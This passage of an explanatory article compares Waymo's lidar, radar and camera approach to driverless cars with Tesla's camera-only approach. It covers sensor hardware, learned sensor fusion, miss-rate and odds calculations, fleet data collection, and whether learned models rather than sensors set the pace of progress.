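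Dolgov supported his case with recordings from Waymo's cars. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image showed almost nothing while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. Other recordings showed people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. Another car caught a tree branch that its wipers could not clear, and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

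Waymo chose these recordings, so they show that such cases happen but not how often. They also don't show what a good camera-only car would have done. In a dust storm, it could slow down or stop, as a careful driver would, and mainly be delayed. The children are a harder case for cameras because an unlit street can look empty until someone steps into the headlights. Before then, the car has no particular reason to slow down.

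Dust also degrades lidar, so the dust storm, too, is weaker evidence for lidar than it seems. Waymo's lidar worked in that storm but might have failed in thicker dust.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, says the company found while training its models that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. This is closer to an experiment than a comparison of Waymo with Tesla, because the company, the cars and the roads can stay the same. However, Axios gives no figures, and better visibility does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. Waymo also designed its cameras to work alongside lidar. A company that planned to use cameras alone might place them differently and train a network to extract more information from them.

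### The sensors on the car

Waymo's fifth-generation hardware is on its Jaguar I-PACE cars. The sixth generation is on the Ojai, a vehicle designed around passengers, and Waymo also plans to install it on the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

| | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |

One of the five older lidars has an all-round view and a range of more than 300 m, and the other four are short-range lidars around the sides of the car (Waymo, 2020). Waymo's description of the system gives the Jaguar's 29 cameras, and Li's *Waymo's 6th-generation hardware has a 'significantly reduced cost'* gives the six radars. For the sixth generation, Waymo (2024) gives the numbers of lidars, radars and cameras and a maximum range of 500 m.

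Waymo removed 16 cameras and one lidar but kept all its radars. The new cameras have 17-megapixel image sensors, so Waymo needs fewer of them to cover the car's surroundings than it would with 5- or 8-megapixel ones (Waymo, 2026). The lower number therefore does not mean that Waymo relies less on cameras. The short-range lidars cover the same areas as the cameras, which lets the software attach an accurate distance to what appears in the image. This matters most close to the car, where a door may open or a cyclist may squeeze past.

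Waymo uses imaging radar, which has finer resolution than ordinary car radar and which Waymo says is better at detecting objects that are stopped or barely moving. The cars also carry microphones that pick up sirens and help work out where they are coming from.

### From sensor data to a driving path

Each kind of sensor has its own encoder, a network that summarises the useful information in raw measurements as a list of numbers called an embedding. The software then combines the embeddings into one description of the scene. Dolgov said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that Waymo does not estimate the scene separately from each sensor and compare the answers, or switch between sensors when conditions change.

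Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a software component called the Sensor Fusion Encoder. It combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce a list of objects and embeddings for later stages. It handles whatever needs a fast reaction.

A second, slower part, the Driving VLM, is a vision-language model, which learns from both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, but the model can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The Driving VLM uses camera data, so even in Waymo's design, the most complex reasoning about a scene relies on cameras. Lidar and radar contribute to the fast part.

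Both parts feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that risks a collision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company would not run a driverless service at scale without this layer.

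All of this comes from the Waymo Foundation Model, a network too large to run in a car. Waymo first adapts it into three large "teacher" models:

- the Driver, which learns to drive;
- the Simulator, which generates traffic that reacts to what the car does;
- the Critic, which looks for bad driving in recordings and simulations.

Each teacher then trains a smaller "student" to imitate it, which is called distillation. The Driver's student runs in the car. Waymo also trains the Driver in the Simulator, using the Critic's judgements as rewards and penalties.

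Waymo trains all the stages together, but it also makes the system output named things such as objects, signs and roads. According to Dolgov, simulating only from pixels would be very inefficient, and the validation layer needs something definite to check. He says the fifth generation's big jump came from making AI the backbone of the system, whereas the fourth used many small models. His case for lidar is therefore compatible with relying on learned models.

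Waymo has also tried using cameras alone in EMMA, a research model built by adapting a vision-language model to output driving paths from camera images. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that it drives surprisingly well in normal conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless service needs. Its weaknesses don't all come from missing lidar, though. It also needs a lot of computing power and can process only a small number of image frames, according to Mathews (2025) in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*.

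### What a second sensor is worth

The usual argument for several kinds of sensor is a multiplication. If a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same object with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Camera and lidar errors are independent if a miss by the camera doesn't make a miss by the lidar more likely. That isn't true in fog, which can impair both sensors at once. Dolgov says fog degrades cameras and may affect lidar more or less than cameras, depending on droplet size.

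Let p be each sensor's miss rate, and let β be the share of its misses that come from a cause that defeats both sensors at once. The chance that both miss an object is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 1 in 1,000:

| Share of misses with a shared cause | Objects both sensors miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

If only one miss in a hundred has a shared cause, the combined miss rate is 11 times the product of the two sensors' individual miss rates, and if one in ten does, it is about 100 times that product. Two sensors still miss far fewer objects than one, but almost all the remaining risk comes from causes they share.

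The best argument for using different kinds of sensor, and for radar in particular, is that they are less likely to fail together. A second camera adds little at night, because darkness affects both. Suppose a car's camera and lidar share 10% of their misses, and both miss the same 101 objects per million. Adding a mediocre radar that misses one object in 100 would cut the number that all three miss to about one per million, if the radar's failures are independent of the others.

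The calculation assumes that each sensor has its own detector and that the car responds if any of them reports an object. Under that rule, false alarms add up. If each of three sensors produces one phantom object an hour, the car will brake unnecessarily about three times an hour. Waymo's joint model avoids this rule, but a flaw in the model can affect how it handles data from every sensor. If it has learned to ignore a certain shape, it may miss an object of that shape no matter how many sensors detected it.

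Waymo does have separate systems for some failures of this kind. Its cars carry independent collision-avoidance systems that can brake if the main system doesn't respond, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop. They also have backup steering, braking and power.

### Why Dolgov says the sensors are not backups

Waymo's software uses all its sensors all the time. Dolgov says in his talk that the different sensors are "not backups to each other". Using them together lets the software act on evidence that would be too weak from one sensor alone.

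Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is standing in a dark patch beside the road start at 1 to 100. A faint shape in the camera image is 20 times as likely if someone is there, so it raises the odds to 1 to 5. A few stray lidar points would do the same on their own. If software judged each sensor separately and reported only what was more likely than not, it would not report a pedestrian. Combining the two pieces of evidence multiplies the original odds by 400, to 4 to 1 in favour of a pedestrian. As with the miss rates, this works only if the two sensors' errors have separate causes.

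On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov described an actual case in which a Waymo responded to weak sensor evidence. The car was edging around a stopped bus in San Francisco when it detected a pedestrian on the far side, slowed down and gave more room. The pedestrian then walked out. Dolgov at first suspected noise or coincidence, because none of the sensors can detect anything through a bus. But pulses from the side lidars had passed under the bus and returned a few noisy reflections from the person's moving feet. Lidar supplied the signal, but only a good model could have interpreted it.

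Waymo has not always described its sensors as Dolgov does. In 2024 it wrote that redundancy provides "safe backup functions", and in February 2026 it described lidar and radar as redundancy for times when a camera's view is limited. Dolgov is right about how the software normally works, but the sensors also serve as backups when one of them is blocked, as they did in the car with the branch.

### The "false summit"

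In a list of lessons published in August 2026, Waymo also argues against Tesla's approach, without naming Tesla. It uses the term "false summit", a peak that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it, for the strategy of improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone. Waymo believes that driverless operation needs a system built for that purpose, which then improves by driving with no human in the car.

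One reason is that human supervision makes it harder to tell how the car would have driven alone. When a human takes over, the recording shows what the human did but not what would have happened otherwise. Many takeovers are precautionary. Engineers can replay the moment in simulation, but they have to guess how other road users would have reacted. A human may also resolve an awkward situation without noticing, for example by rolling forward slightly so another driver can pass.

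Another reason is that a driverless car must handle tasks that a driver-assistance system can leave to the human, such as reaching a safe stop after a fault, picking people up without blocking a driveway, and responding to a police officer's hand signals. So a driver-assistance system can perform very well even if its makers have barely started on these problems.

Dolgov's position is softer than the one in the list. He told Cheeky Pint that the hardest parts of the two problems are very different and that moving from one to the other is "a qualitative jump". But he didn't want to say a company couldn't make it. Waymo itself once relied heavily on recordings of human driving to train its software, so such data clearly helps at the start, and the disagreement is over how far a company can get with it.

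Tesla's growth is already some evidence against Waymo's argument. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* notes that Tesla had reported only 380,000 driverless miles in total, about what Waymo drives in a day. By October, Tesla reported more than that in a single week in Austin. This shows that a company can develop a driver-assistance product into a driverless service of some size, though it doesn't show that Tesla's cars are safe enough. Electrek also reports that Tesla's supporters expect it to overtake Waymo quickly, because they think its software will work almost anywhere once it is good enough.

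The "false summit" argument is about how a company develops its system, so even if Waymo is right, it doesn't show that cars need lidar. The argument would apply equally to a driver-assistance system with lidar, and a company could build a camera-only car for driverless operation from the start.

Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. But Thirumalai said at a conference in 2025 that he would change his mind if someone matched Waymo's safety at its scale with a different system. "We'll take that," he said. He also said that a statistical comparison was not yet possible because companies did not publish comparable safety figures.

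### Maps, expansion and complexity

Before Waymo starts driving in a new area, it makes a detailed map of the lane markings, kerbs, stop signs and crossings. The car then matches live sensor data to this map to find its exact position, much as Junior did with painted lines. Critics object that these maps are expensive to make and that roads change, so a car that depends on a map could be misled by outdated details. It could also be stuck outside the mapped area.

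Waymo replies that it treats the map as a "prior", a starting belief that new evidence can overrule. If snow covers a stop line, the map shows where the line is. If a road crew puts up a temporary stop sign, the car should obey it even though it isn't on the map. The principle is sound, but it works only if the software can detect when the map is wrong, which is the same problem as detecting when a radar is faulty. Thirumalai also told Axios that better AI can't fully make up for a missing map, which suggests that maps matter more to Waymo's service than calling them a "prior" implies. The dispute over maps is separate from the one over lidar, since a camera-only car could also use a detailed map.

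Waymo expanded slowly at first. Dolgov says about eight years passed between its first driverless operation and its first public service in four cities. He contrasts this with early 2026, when Waymo opened four new cities to riders in one day. Electrek counted Waymo in 15 US cities by August, and that month Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone (Waymo, 2026).

Alex Kendall, chief executive of Wayve, wants to expand differently. He told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that Wayve aims to supply many fleets and carmakers, so it needs one model that adapts quickly to each, because a separate network for every application would overload the company. Dolgov replies that Waymo's core technology already generalises well, and that driving on the other side of the road is not especially hard for a computer. But he accepts that Waymo could not use its San Francisco software in London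 without local data, some specialisation and a new round of testing. Waymo also needs new hardware for cold winters, including heaters and cleaning systems for the sensors.

Little of that work comes from lidar. A camera-only service would also have to show that its cars work in each city, keep their lenses clear of ice, and find somewhere to charge them, so Waymo's pace is poor evidence that extra sensors slow a company down.

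A more direct drawback of adding sensors is complexity, which Dolgov concedes. Each sensor needs calibration and cleaning, and a faulty one can cause errors in the rest of the system, as when a badly calibrated lidar made Boss stop for bare ground in 2007. Waymo has tried to simplify both the software and the hardware. It has replaced many specialised models with fewer, larger ones, and reduced the number of cameras, lidars and radars from 40 to 23 in its new hardware. Dolgov says that nearly the same software runs on the old and new hardware. He also expects lidar prices to keep falling, which would weaken the objection on cost.

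The number of sensors still matters to anyone running a fleet. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing a fault on any given day. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, roughly the size Dolgov gave in early 2026, the older hardware would produce about 12 faults a day and the newer about seven. A car with fewer sensors would have faults less often, but each fault would leave it with fewer working sensors for the drive home.

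## Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla's engineers argue that camera images contain enough information for a computer to drive, because people drive by sight on roads designed for human vision. They also argue that extra sensors create conflicts, and that a huge fleet of cheap, similar cars can supply the data needed to train a network. Most of the public arguments come from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, Andrej Karpathy, who led its self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team now.

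### How Tesla dropped its other sensors

When Tesla announced in 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, they had a forward-facing radar as well as cameras, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025). The bumpers also held 12 ultrasonic sensors, which measure the distance to nearby objects by timing echoes of high-pitched sound. Tesla had barely begun developing its own computer vision. When Karpathy arrived in 2017, he found two people training neural networks, while the company was replacing vision software from a supplier, Mobileye, according to Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis*.

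In April 2019, at a presentation called Autonomy Day, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said anyone relying on it was "doomed". He also predicted that by mid-2020 Tesla would have over a million cars on the road with "full self-driving hardware, feature complete". Miller notes that this prediction had not come true by late 2025.

Tesla then removed the other sensors from its new cars, starting with its cheaper models.

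| Sensor | Model 3 and Model Y | Model S and Model X | Features limited or missing at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | From May 2021 | 2022 | Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, worked only up to 75 mph |
| Ultrasonic | From October 2022 | 2023 | Parking alerts, automatic parking, and moving the car by phone app |

Electrek (2022) reports that the limit on Autosteer lasted until May 2022. Tesla's engineers had reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep radar, but he overruled them. Tesla's later service bulletin, *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023), covers switching off the radar in some Model S cars.

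*Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* (Thubron) reports Tesla's claim that cars without radar had matched or improved on the active-safety performance of cars with it. But many owners complained of more "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, according to *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* (Templeton, 2022). Both could be true, because safety ratings mainly test whether a car brakes for real obstacles. The missing features, however, show that Tesla removed the sensors before its software could fully replace them.

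Around 2023 Tesla also replaced its old driving code with an end-to-end model. Elluswamy explained that a modular system was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and gave its first rides without them in January 2026. The change took months to spread, and in August *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the whole fleet appeared to be running without supervision. The Cybercab joined the fleet in September, and by September 22 Tesla had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas, according to TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘*. Tesla says private buyers may receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026, but *Tesla wants to sell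 you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) points out that they would not be able to use them yet.

### The example of human drivers

"You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes," Karpathy told the Autonomy Day audience, "and you still ended up here." Eyes, like cameras, are passive sensors. If a person can drive safely using the light that reaches their eyes, that light must contain enough information for the task. The remaining problem is to build a network that can extract it.

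Signs, traffic lights and lane markings convey information visually, so every driverless car needs good computer vision. Karpathy called lidar a "crutch" because it lets a team make quick progress while putting off the vision problem it will eventually have to solve. He argued in 2021 that once vision works, it can work anywhere on earth.

Few engineers dispute that vision is necessary. Roads are designed for human eyes, which is a reason to put cameras on a car, but it doesn't follow that the car needs no other sensors. A network could be excellent at reading traffic lights and still be poor at detecting a pedestrian on an unlit road.

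Human drivers show that sight can be enough, but only for a driver with human eyes and a human brain. The eyes are easier to match than the brain. At the centre of gaze, normal eyesight resolves details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) across. In a five-megapixel image 2,600 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.2 arcminutes if the lens takes in 50 degrees, and 2.8 if it takes in 120. A camera therefore comes close to the eye's sharpness only if its view is narrow. Miller adds that eyes have separate cells for low light. But a set of cameras covers every direction at once, while a driver has to turn their head.

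Matching the brain is harder. Templeton compares this to flight. Birds prove that flapping wings work, but aircraft designers succeeded by using what machines do well. Computers are still worse than brains at interpreting unfamiliar scenes, so it may be easier to give them better measurements than to copy human perception. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2022, because neural networks have improved a great deal, but it is still a reason an engineer might choose lidar while agreeing that sight is enough in principle.

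Tesla can also argue that people could drive more safely by sight than their crash rates suggest, because many crashes happen when drivers are drunk, tired or distracted. Elluswamy says a computer is never distracted and "doesn't argue with its spouse". A camera-only car could therefore be safer than the average human driver even if it saw no better. This argument is weaker for crashes in which an attentive driver could not have seen the danger in time. Dolgov's flattening curve concerns the crashes that remain after the avoidable mistakes are gone.

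On 3 October 2026, when Tesla extended its Austin hours from 10 pm to 11 pm, Musk said the main obstacle to running later was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". When the service launched, with employees aboard, it took requests until midnight. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, treats the remark as an admission that the cars need lidar.

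Lidar would help because it does not depend on light or contrast, but perhaps less than Lambert implies. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 10 cm apart at 30 m, so only one or two would hit a kitten 15 cm tall. Many human drivers would also fail to see the kitten, but Tesla is holding its cars to a higher standard than human drivers meet. The fact that people drive by sight can't show that cameras are enough to meet that standard. It also doesn't show how well cameras cope with glare, fog and dust, which US regulators began investigating in Tesla's cars in 2024.

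### From eight cameras to a driving path

"Camera-only" describes how a Tesla observes its surroundings. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) reports that the network also takes in the car's own motion, its route, map data and sound. Tesla has disclosed little about how the current network works internally. The clearest accounts of the intermediate steps are in talks that Karpathy gave in 2021 and Elluswamy in 2023, when the system's parts were more separate.

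Eight cameras record video in all directions. A network first turns each image into features, lists of numbers much like Waymo's embeddings. A transformer, the type of network used in large language models, then merges the features from all eight views. It calculates how much weight to give each part of each image for each place around the car. If half a lorry appears in a front camera and the other half in a side camera, the merged features can represent a single lorry. The network also merges features over time, so it can estimate speed and track a cyclist who passes behind a van.

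The network uses these features to estimate occupancy. It divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates the probability that each one is occupied and how whatever fills it is moving. Elluswamy (2023), in *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote*, stressed that the network does not need to classify an object to detect it. It can mark the voxels filled by a mattress on the road as occupied even if the training data had no label for mattresses. Tesla told customers that this output let it replace the ultrasonic sensors.

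Smaller voxels capture finer shapes but need more computing. A space 100 m long, 100 m wide and 5 m high contains 400,000 voxels if each is half a metre across, and 3.2 million if each is a quarter of a metre.

Occupancy gives a camera-only car something like lidar's ability to detect unfamiliar objects. But occupancy is a learned estimate, not a direct measurement like a lidar return, so it can fail when a shape or the lighting is too unlike the training data. Elluswamy also acknowledged that occupancy leaves out things that matter to a driver. For example, smoke and flying paper fill space, but a car can drive through them.

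Lanes fork and merge, so the network uses another method for them, predicting them piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. If it assigns a 60% probability to a road having one lane and 40% to it having two, averaging would give a useless 1.4 lanes. Predicting in pieces lets it select one or the other.

In 2023 Elluswamy described planning as one more task for the network. The current model maps its inputs directly to the next steering and acceleration commands. To show why this is difficult, he gives the example of seven five-megapixel cameras and 30 seconds of history, which produce about two billion tokens, or small units of data. The network has to reduce these to two, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so many inputs, it can easily learn a false connection. If branches happened to sway in many clips where drivers braked, it might learn to brake for swaying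 branches.

When training succeeds, the model can learn judgements that would be hard to write as rules. Elluswamy showed a clip of a Tesla avoiding a large puddle by briefly using the oncoming lane, which was clear for a long way. In another clip, a car ahead began to spin towards a barrier, and the Tesla slowed before that car hit the barrier and came back across the road. A car following a rule that only checked whether the other car was heading into its path would have reacted later. Tesla chose which clips to show, as Waymo did with its recordings.

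The model also produces outputs that engineers can inspect, including detected vehicles, a 3D reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words. If the car parks too close to another, engineers can check whether the model misjudged the distance. But the model could still steer into a row of cones that it had reconstructed correctly.

Each car has two processors that run copies of the network and check each other. If one fails, the other can drive. The second processor protects against a broken chip much better than against a mistake by the network, because both copies are likely to make the same mistake.

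### What the fleet can teach

Because cameras are cheap, Tesla can put them in every car it sells, and its customers do most of the driving that produces its data. Tesla says it has over three million cars across every US state, and that they drive more than 30 billion miles a year. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would happen to that fleet about 3,000 times a year. Waymo's driverless cars, which drive about 380,000 miles a day, would encounter it about 14 times a year. The size of its fleet is Tesla's strongest argument, because the rarest situations are the hardest for a small fleet to cover.

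The cars can't upload everything, so Tesla uses triggers, which are conditions that make a car save a clip. Karpathy's team found more than 200, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). Some fired when cameras disagreed with each other or with the radar. Others fired in situations that engineers expected to be difficult, such as entering a tunnel or following a car with something on its roof. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports that in an earlier project, Tesla gathered tens of thousands of new examples to improve its recognition of stop signs.

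Each clip then needs labels for the objects in it and their distances and speeds. Tesla produces most of these labels automatically, using networks too large and slow to run in a car. These networks can also use later frames to label earlier ones. If a lorry is 40 m ahead when dust hides it and 30 m ahead when it reappears two seconds later, they can estimate that it was about 35 m away one second in. The car's network then trains on that estimate, although it receives only the frames up to that moment.

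In 2021 Tesla also used radar to check the labels and people to correct them. The resulting dataset held a million 10-second clips, about 2,800 hours of driving, with six billion labelled objects. Tesla tested new versions of the network in "shadow mode", running them in customers' cars without letting them control the driving. Engineers compared the outputs with those of the older network, the radar readings and the driver's actions, then collected more clips of situations where they differed. The team went through this cycle seven times.

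By 2023 Tesla was also combining clips from different cars that had driven through the same place. Software aligned their paths, reconstructed the road in 3D and labelled its lanes and traffic lights. Tesla now trains a simulator on the same data. The driving network outputs an action for a given scene, and the simulator uses both to generate the next scene. Engineers used it to test newer software on a night-time clip in which a Tesla had come too close to a person walking a dog, and the simulated car gave them more room.

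Tesla has also used lidar in this work. Luminar, a lidar maker, disclosed that Tesla was its largest customer in early 2024, accounting for over 10% of its $21 million in quarterly revenue. TimesLIVE's *Luminar says Tesla is biggest customer for its lidar sensors* (2024) says it was unclear where Tesla used the sensors, but Optics & Photonics News' *Eventful Times for Luminar Technologies* reports that Tesla was known to use lidar to test and validate its vision data. Teslarati quotes Musk's response, "We don't need them even for that anymore", which implies that Tesla once did. This shows that lidar was useful to Tesla, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a fool's errand. It doesn't refute the case for cameras, because a company can use lidar to check its cameras' depth estimates and still sell cars without it.

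The fleet's size helps only if the cars save the right clips. If a network fails to detect a grey kitten, its own output gives no reason to save the clip. The mistake might still be revealed if the driver brakes, another camera has a better view, or a different type of sensor detects the animal. Tesla lost one of these checks when it removed radar from its cars. A robotaxi also has no driver to brake, so supervised cars remain valuable for finding mistakes.

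Labelling with hindsight has a similar limit. Once a pedestrian is clear in the images at 20 m, the software can label the faint smudge they made at 60 m. If the cameras never capture the pedestrian clearly, it has no clear image to work back from. Karpathy said that success was "guaranteed" with a large network and a large, clean, diverse dataset, but most of the difficulty with rare events is getting clean, diverse data.

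Some evidence from outside Tesla supports using cars with cheap cameras to learn how people drive. Woven by Toyota's *Powering Data-Driven Autonomy at Scale with Camera Data* reports that the company's planning model improved as it trained on more human driving, and that it could learn from data collected with stereo cameras that cost 90% less than the company's previous sensors. The paper doesn't show that a driverless car can rely on the same cameras to detect every hazard.

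Tesla's cars are also less alike than the argument implies. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk said in December 2026 that an older chip, found in about four million cars, has a fault that leaves it with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. Those cars can still collect clips, but they may not be able to run the network that the clips help train.

### When sensors disagree

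In August 2025, after Uber's chief executive praised combining cameras, radar and lidar, Musk asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said this ambiguity made cars less safe and that Tesla had turned off its radars because of it.

For example, as a car approaches a bridge, its radar may detect something stationary ahead while its cameras show a clear road. If the software always trusts the radar, the car may brake hard on a motorway for no reason, and the car behind may hit it. If the software always trusts the cameras, the radar has no effect.

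Karpathy said in 2021 that Tesla's vision had become a hundred times better than its radar, which was "starting to contribute noise". He didn't define the comparison, but suppose the variance of the radar's error was a hundred times that of the cameras', making its typical error ten times as large. The best weighted average would give the radar about 1% of the weight and reduce the error by only 0.5% compared with cameras alone. Weighting both sensors equally would make the error five times as large. In ordinary conditions, then, adding a much weaker sensor helps little, and combining it badly can greatly increase the error.

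The main reason to carry radar, though, is for conditions such as fog, and the car can weigh both sensors' reports instead of always trusting one. Suppose the odds that a stopped vehicle is blocking the lane start at 1 to 10,000. The radar reports an object for 90% of stopped vehicles and, because of bridges and signs, 1% of the time when the lane is clear, so its report multiplies the odds by 90. In good weather, the cameras miss only 1% of stopped vehicles, so their report of a clear lane divides the odds by about 100. The result is roughly 1 to 11,000, and the car should carry on. If fog makes the cameras miss half of stopped vehicles, their report only halves the odds, leaving them at about 1 to 220, which is high enough to justify slowing down.

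In learned fusion, which Waymo uses, a network learns from examples how much to trust each sensor at a given moment. Jesse Levinson of Zoox told Templeton that more sensors bring more work and noise, but that good fusion makes them worth having. Musk has conceded part of the point. In a 2021 private message to Electrek's editor, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", though he said no such radar existed. The editor replied with examples, and Waymo's cars now carry such radars. Musk's objection therefore applied much more strongly to the radar in Tesla's cars than to sensor fusion in general.

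His evidence against Waymo was also poor. He claimed in 2025 that Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways" because of sensor conflicts, but Waymo had been testing them on freeways with nobody at the wheel for years.

A serious drawback of learned fusion is that engineers can't easily check it. No single number in the network records how much weight it gives radar in fog. To find out, engineers have to blank out, shift or corrupt one sensor's data and see how the driving changes. If cameras, lidar and radar can each be working, degraded or broken, there are 27 combinations to test in every type of weather, compared with three for cameras alone. Waymo's engineers can check the named objects that its fusion software outputs, but they can't tell from those objects how the network reached them.

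Removing radar and lidar leaves fewer conflicts between sensors, but a camera-only car still needs fusion. Low sun may dazzle one camera while another, overlapping it, has a clear view, and a shape may appear in one frame but not the next. Tesla used triggers to search for disagreements between cameras. Its end-to-end model has to learn how to resolve these conflicts, and that learning is just as hard to inspect.

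Karpathy gave a more practical version of the argument in 2022, after leaving Tesla. Every sensor needs a supplier, calibration, software and its own data pipeline, and the work starts again when the part changes. Even if combining sensors works, the engineers doing it might achieve more by improving vision. The argument especially suits a carmaker, which pays for each part in millions of cars, while a robotaxi company can spread the cost of a sensor over many more rides. But it depends on vision being good enough already, or soon becoming so. Templeton replied that a simple system that doesn't yet work is not really simpler than a complex one that does. Tesla has weakened that reply by running driverless cars in Texas, though the early closing time in Austin suggests that its vision is not yet good enough for every hour of the day.

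In 2022 Karpathy predicted that other companies would eventually drop their extra sensors too, but Waymo has so far kept cameras, lidar and radar. According to Business Insider, he said on the podcast No Priors in 2024 that Tesla has a software problem and Waymo has a hardware problem, and that he still favoured Tesla.

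## The case that learned models, not sensors, set the pace

Tesla and Waymo disagree about lidar, but both rebuilt their software around learned models. Waymo (2023) described machine learning as "the backbone of our Driver" around the time Tesla replaced its old driving code with an end-to-end model. A third view is that this shift mattered much more than the choice of sensors. Sensors were good enough years before anyone could hail a driverless car, but companies had to wait for better models, more data and faster computers. The newsletter article *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up* expresses the idea as "deep learning is ready for the real world".

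Learned models could have set the pace at Waymo even if Dolgov is right that full autonomy needs lidar, because the pace depends on which necessary component is ready last. Suppose a driverless car needs a good sensor, a good model and a fast computer. If the sensor is ready first, a service can't open until the model and the computer are ready too.

Sensors and models improved over the same period, so simply comparing early self-driving cars with recent ones can't separate the two kinds of progress. In 2008, Boss's designers thought that no sensor on the market was sufficient for town driving, and by 2020 Waymo had a lidar with a range of more than 300 m. The most useful cases are those where driving improved while the hardware stayed roughly the same, as when new software cut Stanley's false alarms with the same five lidars.

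### Tesla's software on unchanged cameras

From 2019 to early 2023, Tesla fitted its cars with a computer and cameras that it calls Hardware 3, or HW3. At first the software mainly kept these cars in their lane and changed lanes on motorways. The same cars can now drive across a city while the owner supervises, and Tesla has since switched off the radar in some of them. New software brought a large gain with the same cameras.

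The size of the improvement is much harder to determine. Owners log their drives on volunteer websites such as the FSD Community Tracker, which compares the distance between disengagements, or takeovers by the driver, across software versions. The owners choose which drives to log and decide which takeovers were critical. Someone who has come to trust the software may wait longer before taking over, which improves the score even if the software hasn't changed. The mix of cars also shifts as owners buy newer Teslas with better cameras and computers, so only counts limited to HW3 cars hold the hardware fixed.

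Chance adds further uncertainty. If owners log 20,000 miles on a new version and report 10 critical takeovers, the average is one per 2,000 miles, but the true rate could plausibly be between one per 1,100 miles and one per 4,200. If they had reported 20 takeovers over the same distance on the previous version, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten between two equally good versions. Tesla could measure the gain far better by assigning two versions at random to similar HW3 cars and comparing crashes or hard braking.

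Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot Director shares insights on FSD V12.5 Hardware 3 rollout* reports Elluswamy's claim that HW3 cars running version 12.5 performed about as well as newer cars, despite using a smaller model. HW3's cameras record about 1.2 megapixels each, compared with about five for the newer cars' cameras. If he was right, neither sharper images nor a larger model made much difference at that stage.

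By April 2026, Musk had conceded that HW3 cars could not drive unsupervised. He said their cameras, as well as their computers, were inadequate, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). About four million cars would need both replaced, according to Quartz (2026).

Elluswamy's claim and Musk's concession can both be true if Dolgov is right about the flattening curve, because the cameras' limits would show only once software failures were rare. Tesla's gains in supervised driving are therefore good evidence that models set the pace up to that point, but they can't show that the cameras are good enough for unsupervised driving.

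### Waymo's fewer sensors

Waymo's newest hardware has a total of 23 cameras, lidars and radars, down from 40. The sensors also improved, so the drop may not show that a better model needs less sensor data. The new hardware's 13 cameras, with 17 megapixels each, record about 221 million pixels at a time. If the 29 older cameras had 8 megapixels each, they recorded about 232 million. Waymo may therefore have cut the number of cameras by more than half while giving its software nearly as much detail.

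Waymo introduced the Jaguar's sensors in 2020, and Jaguars have driven most of the company's 200 million driverless miles. Waymo had one public service area in 2020 and served 15 US cities by August 2026. The Jaguar's sensors were already available in 2020, so they can't explain why most of that expansion came so late. Better software probably explains part of the timing, but Waymo also needed permits, money and thousands of cars.

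Dolgov attributes the fifth generation's big jump to making AI the backbone of the system. But that generation also had new lidars, cameras and radars, so his account doesn't show how much of the jump came from learning and how much from better sensing.

### A scaling law for driving

Researchers have found that a language model's errors fall predictably as they train it with more computing power, a pattern called a scaling law. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues tested whether the same holds for driving. Their models take five seconds of a scene's history and predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The models build each path by picking short movements from a fixed list, much as a language model picks words.

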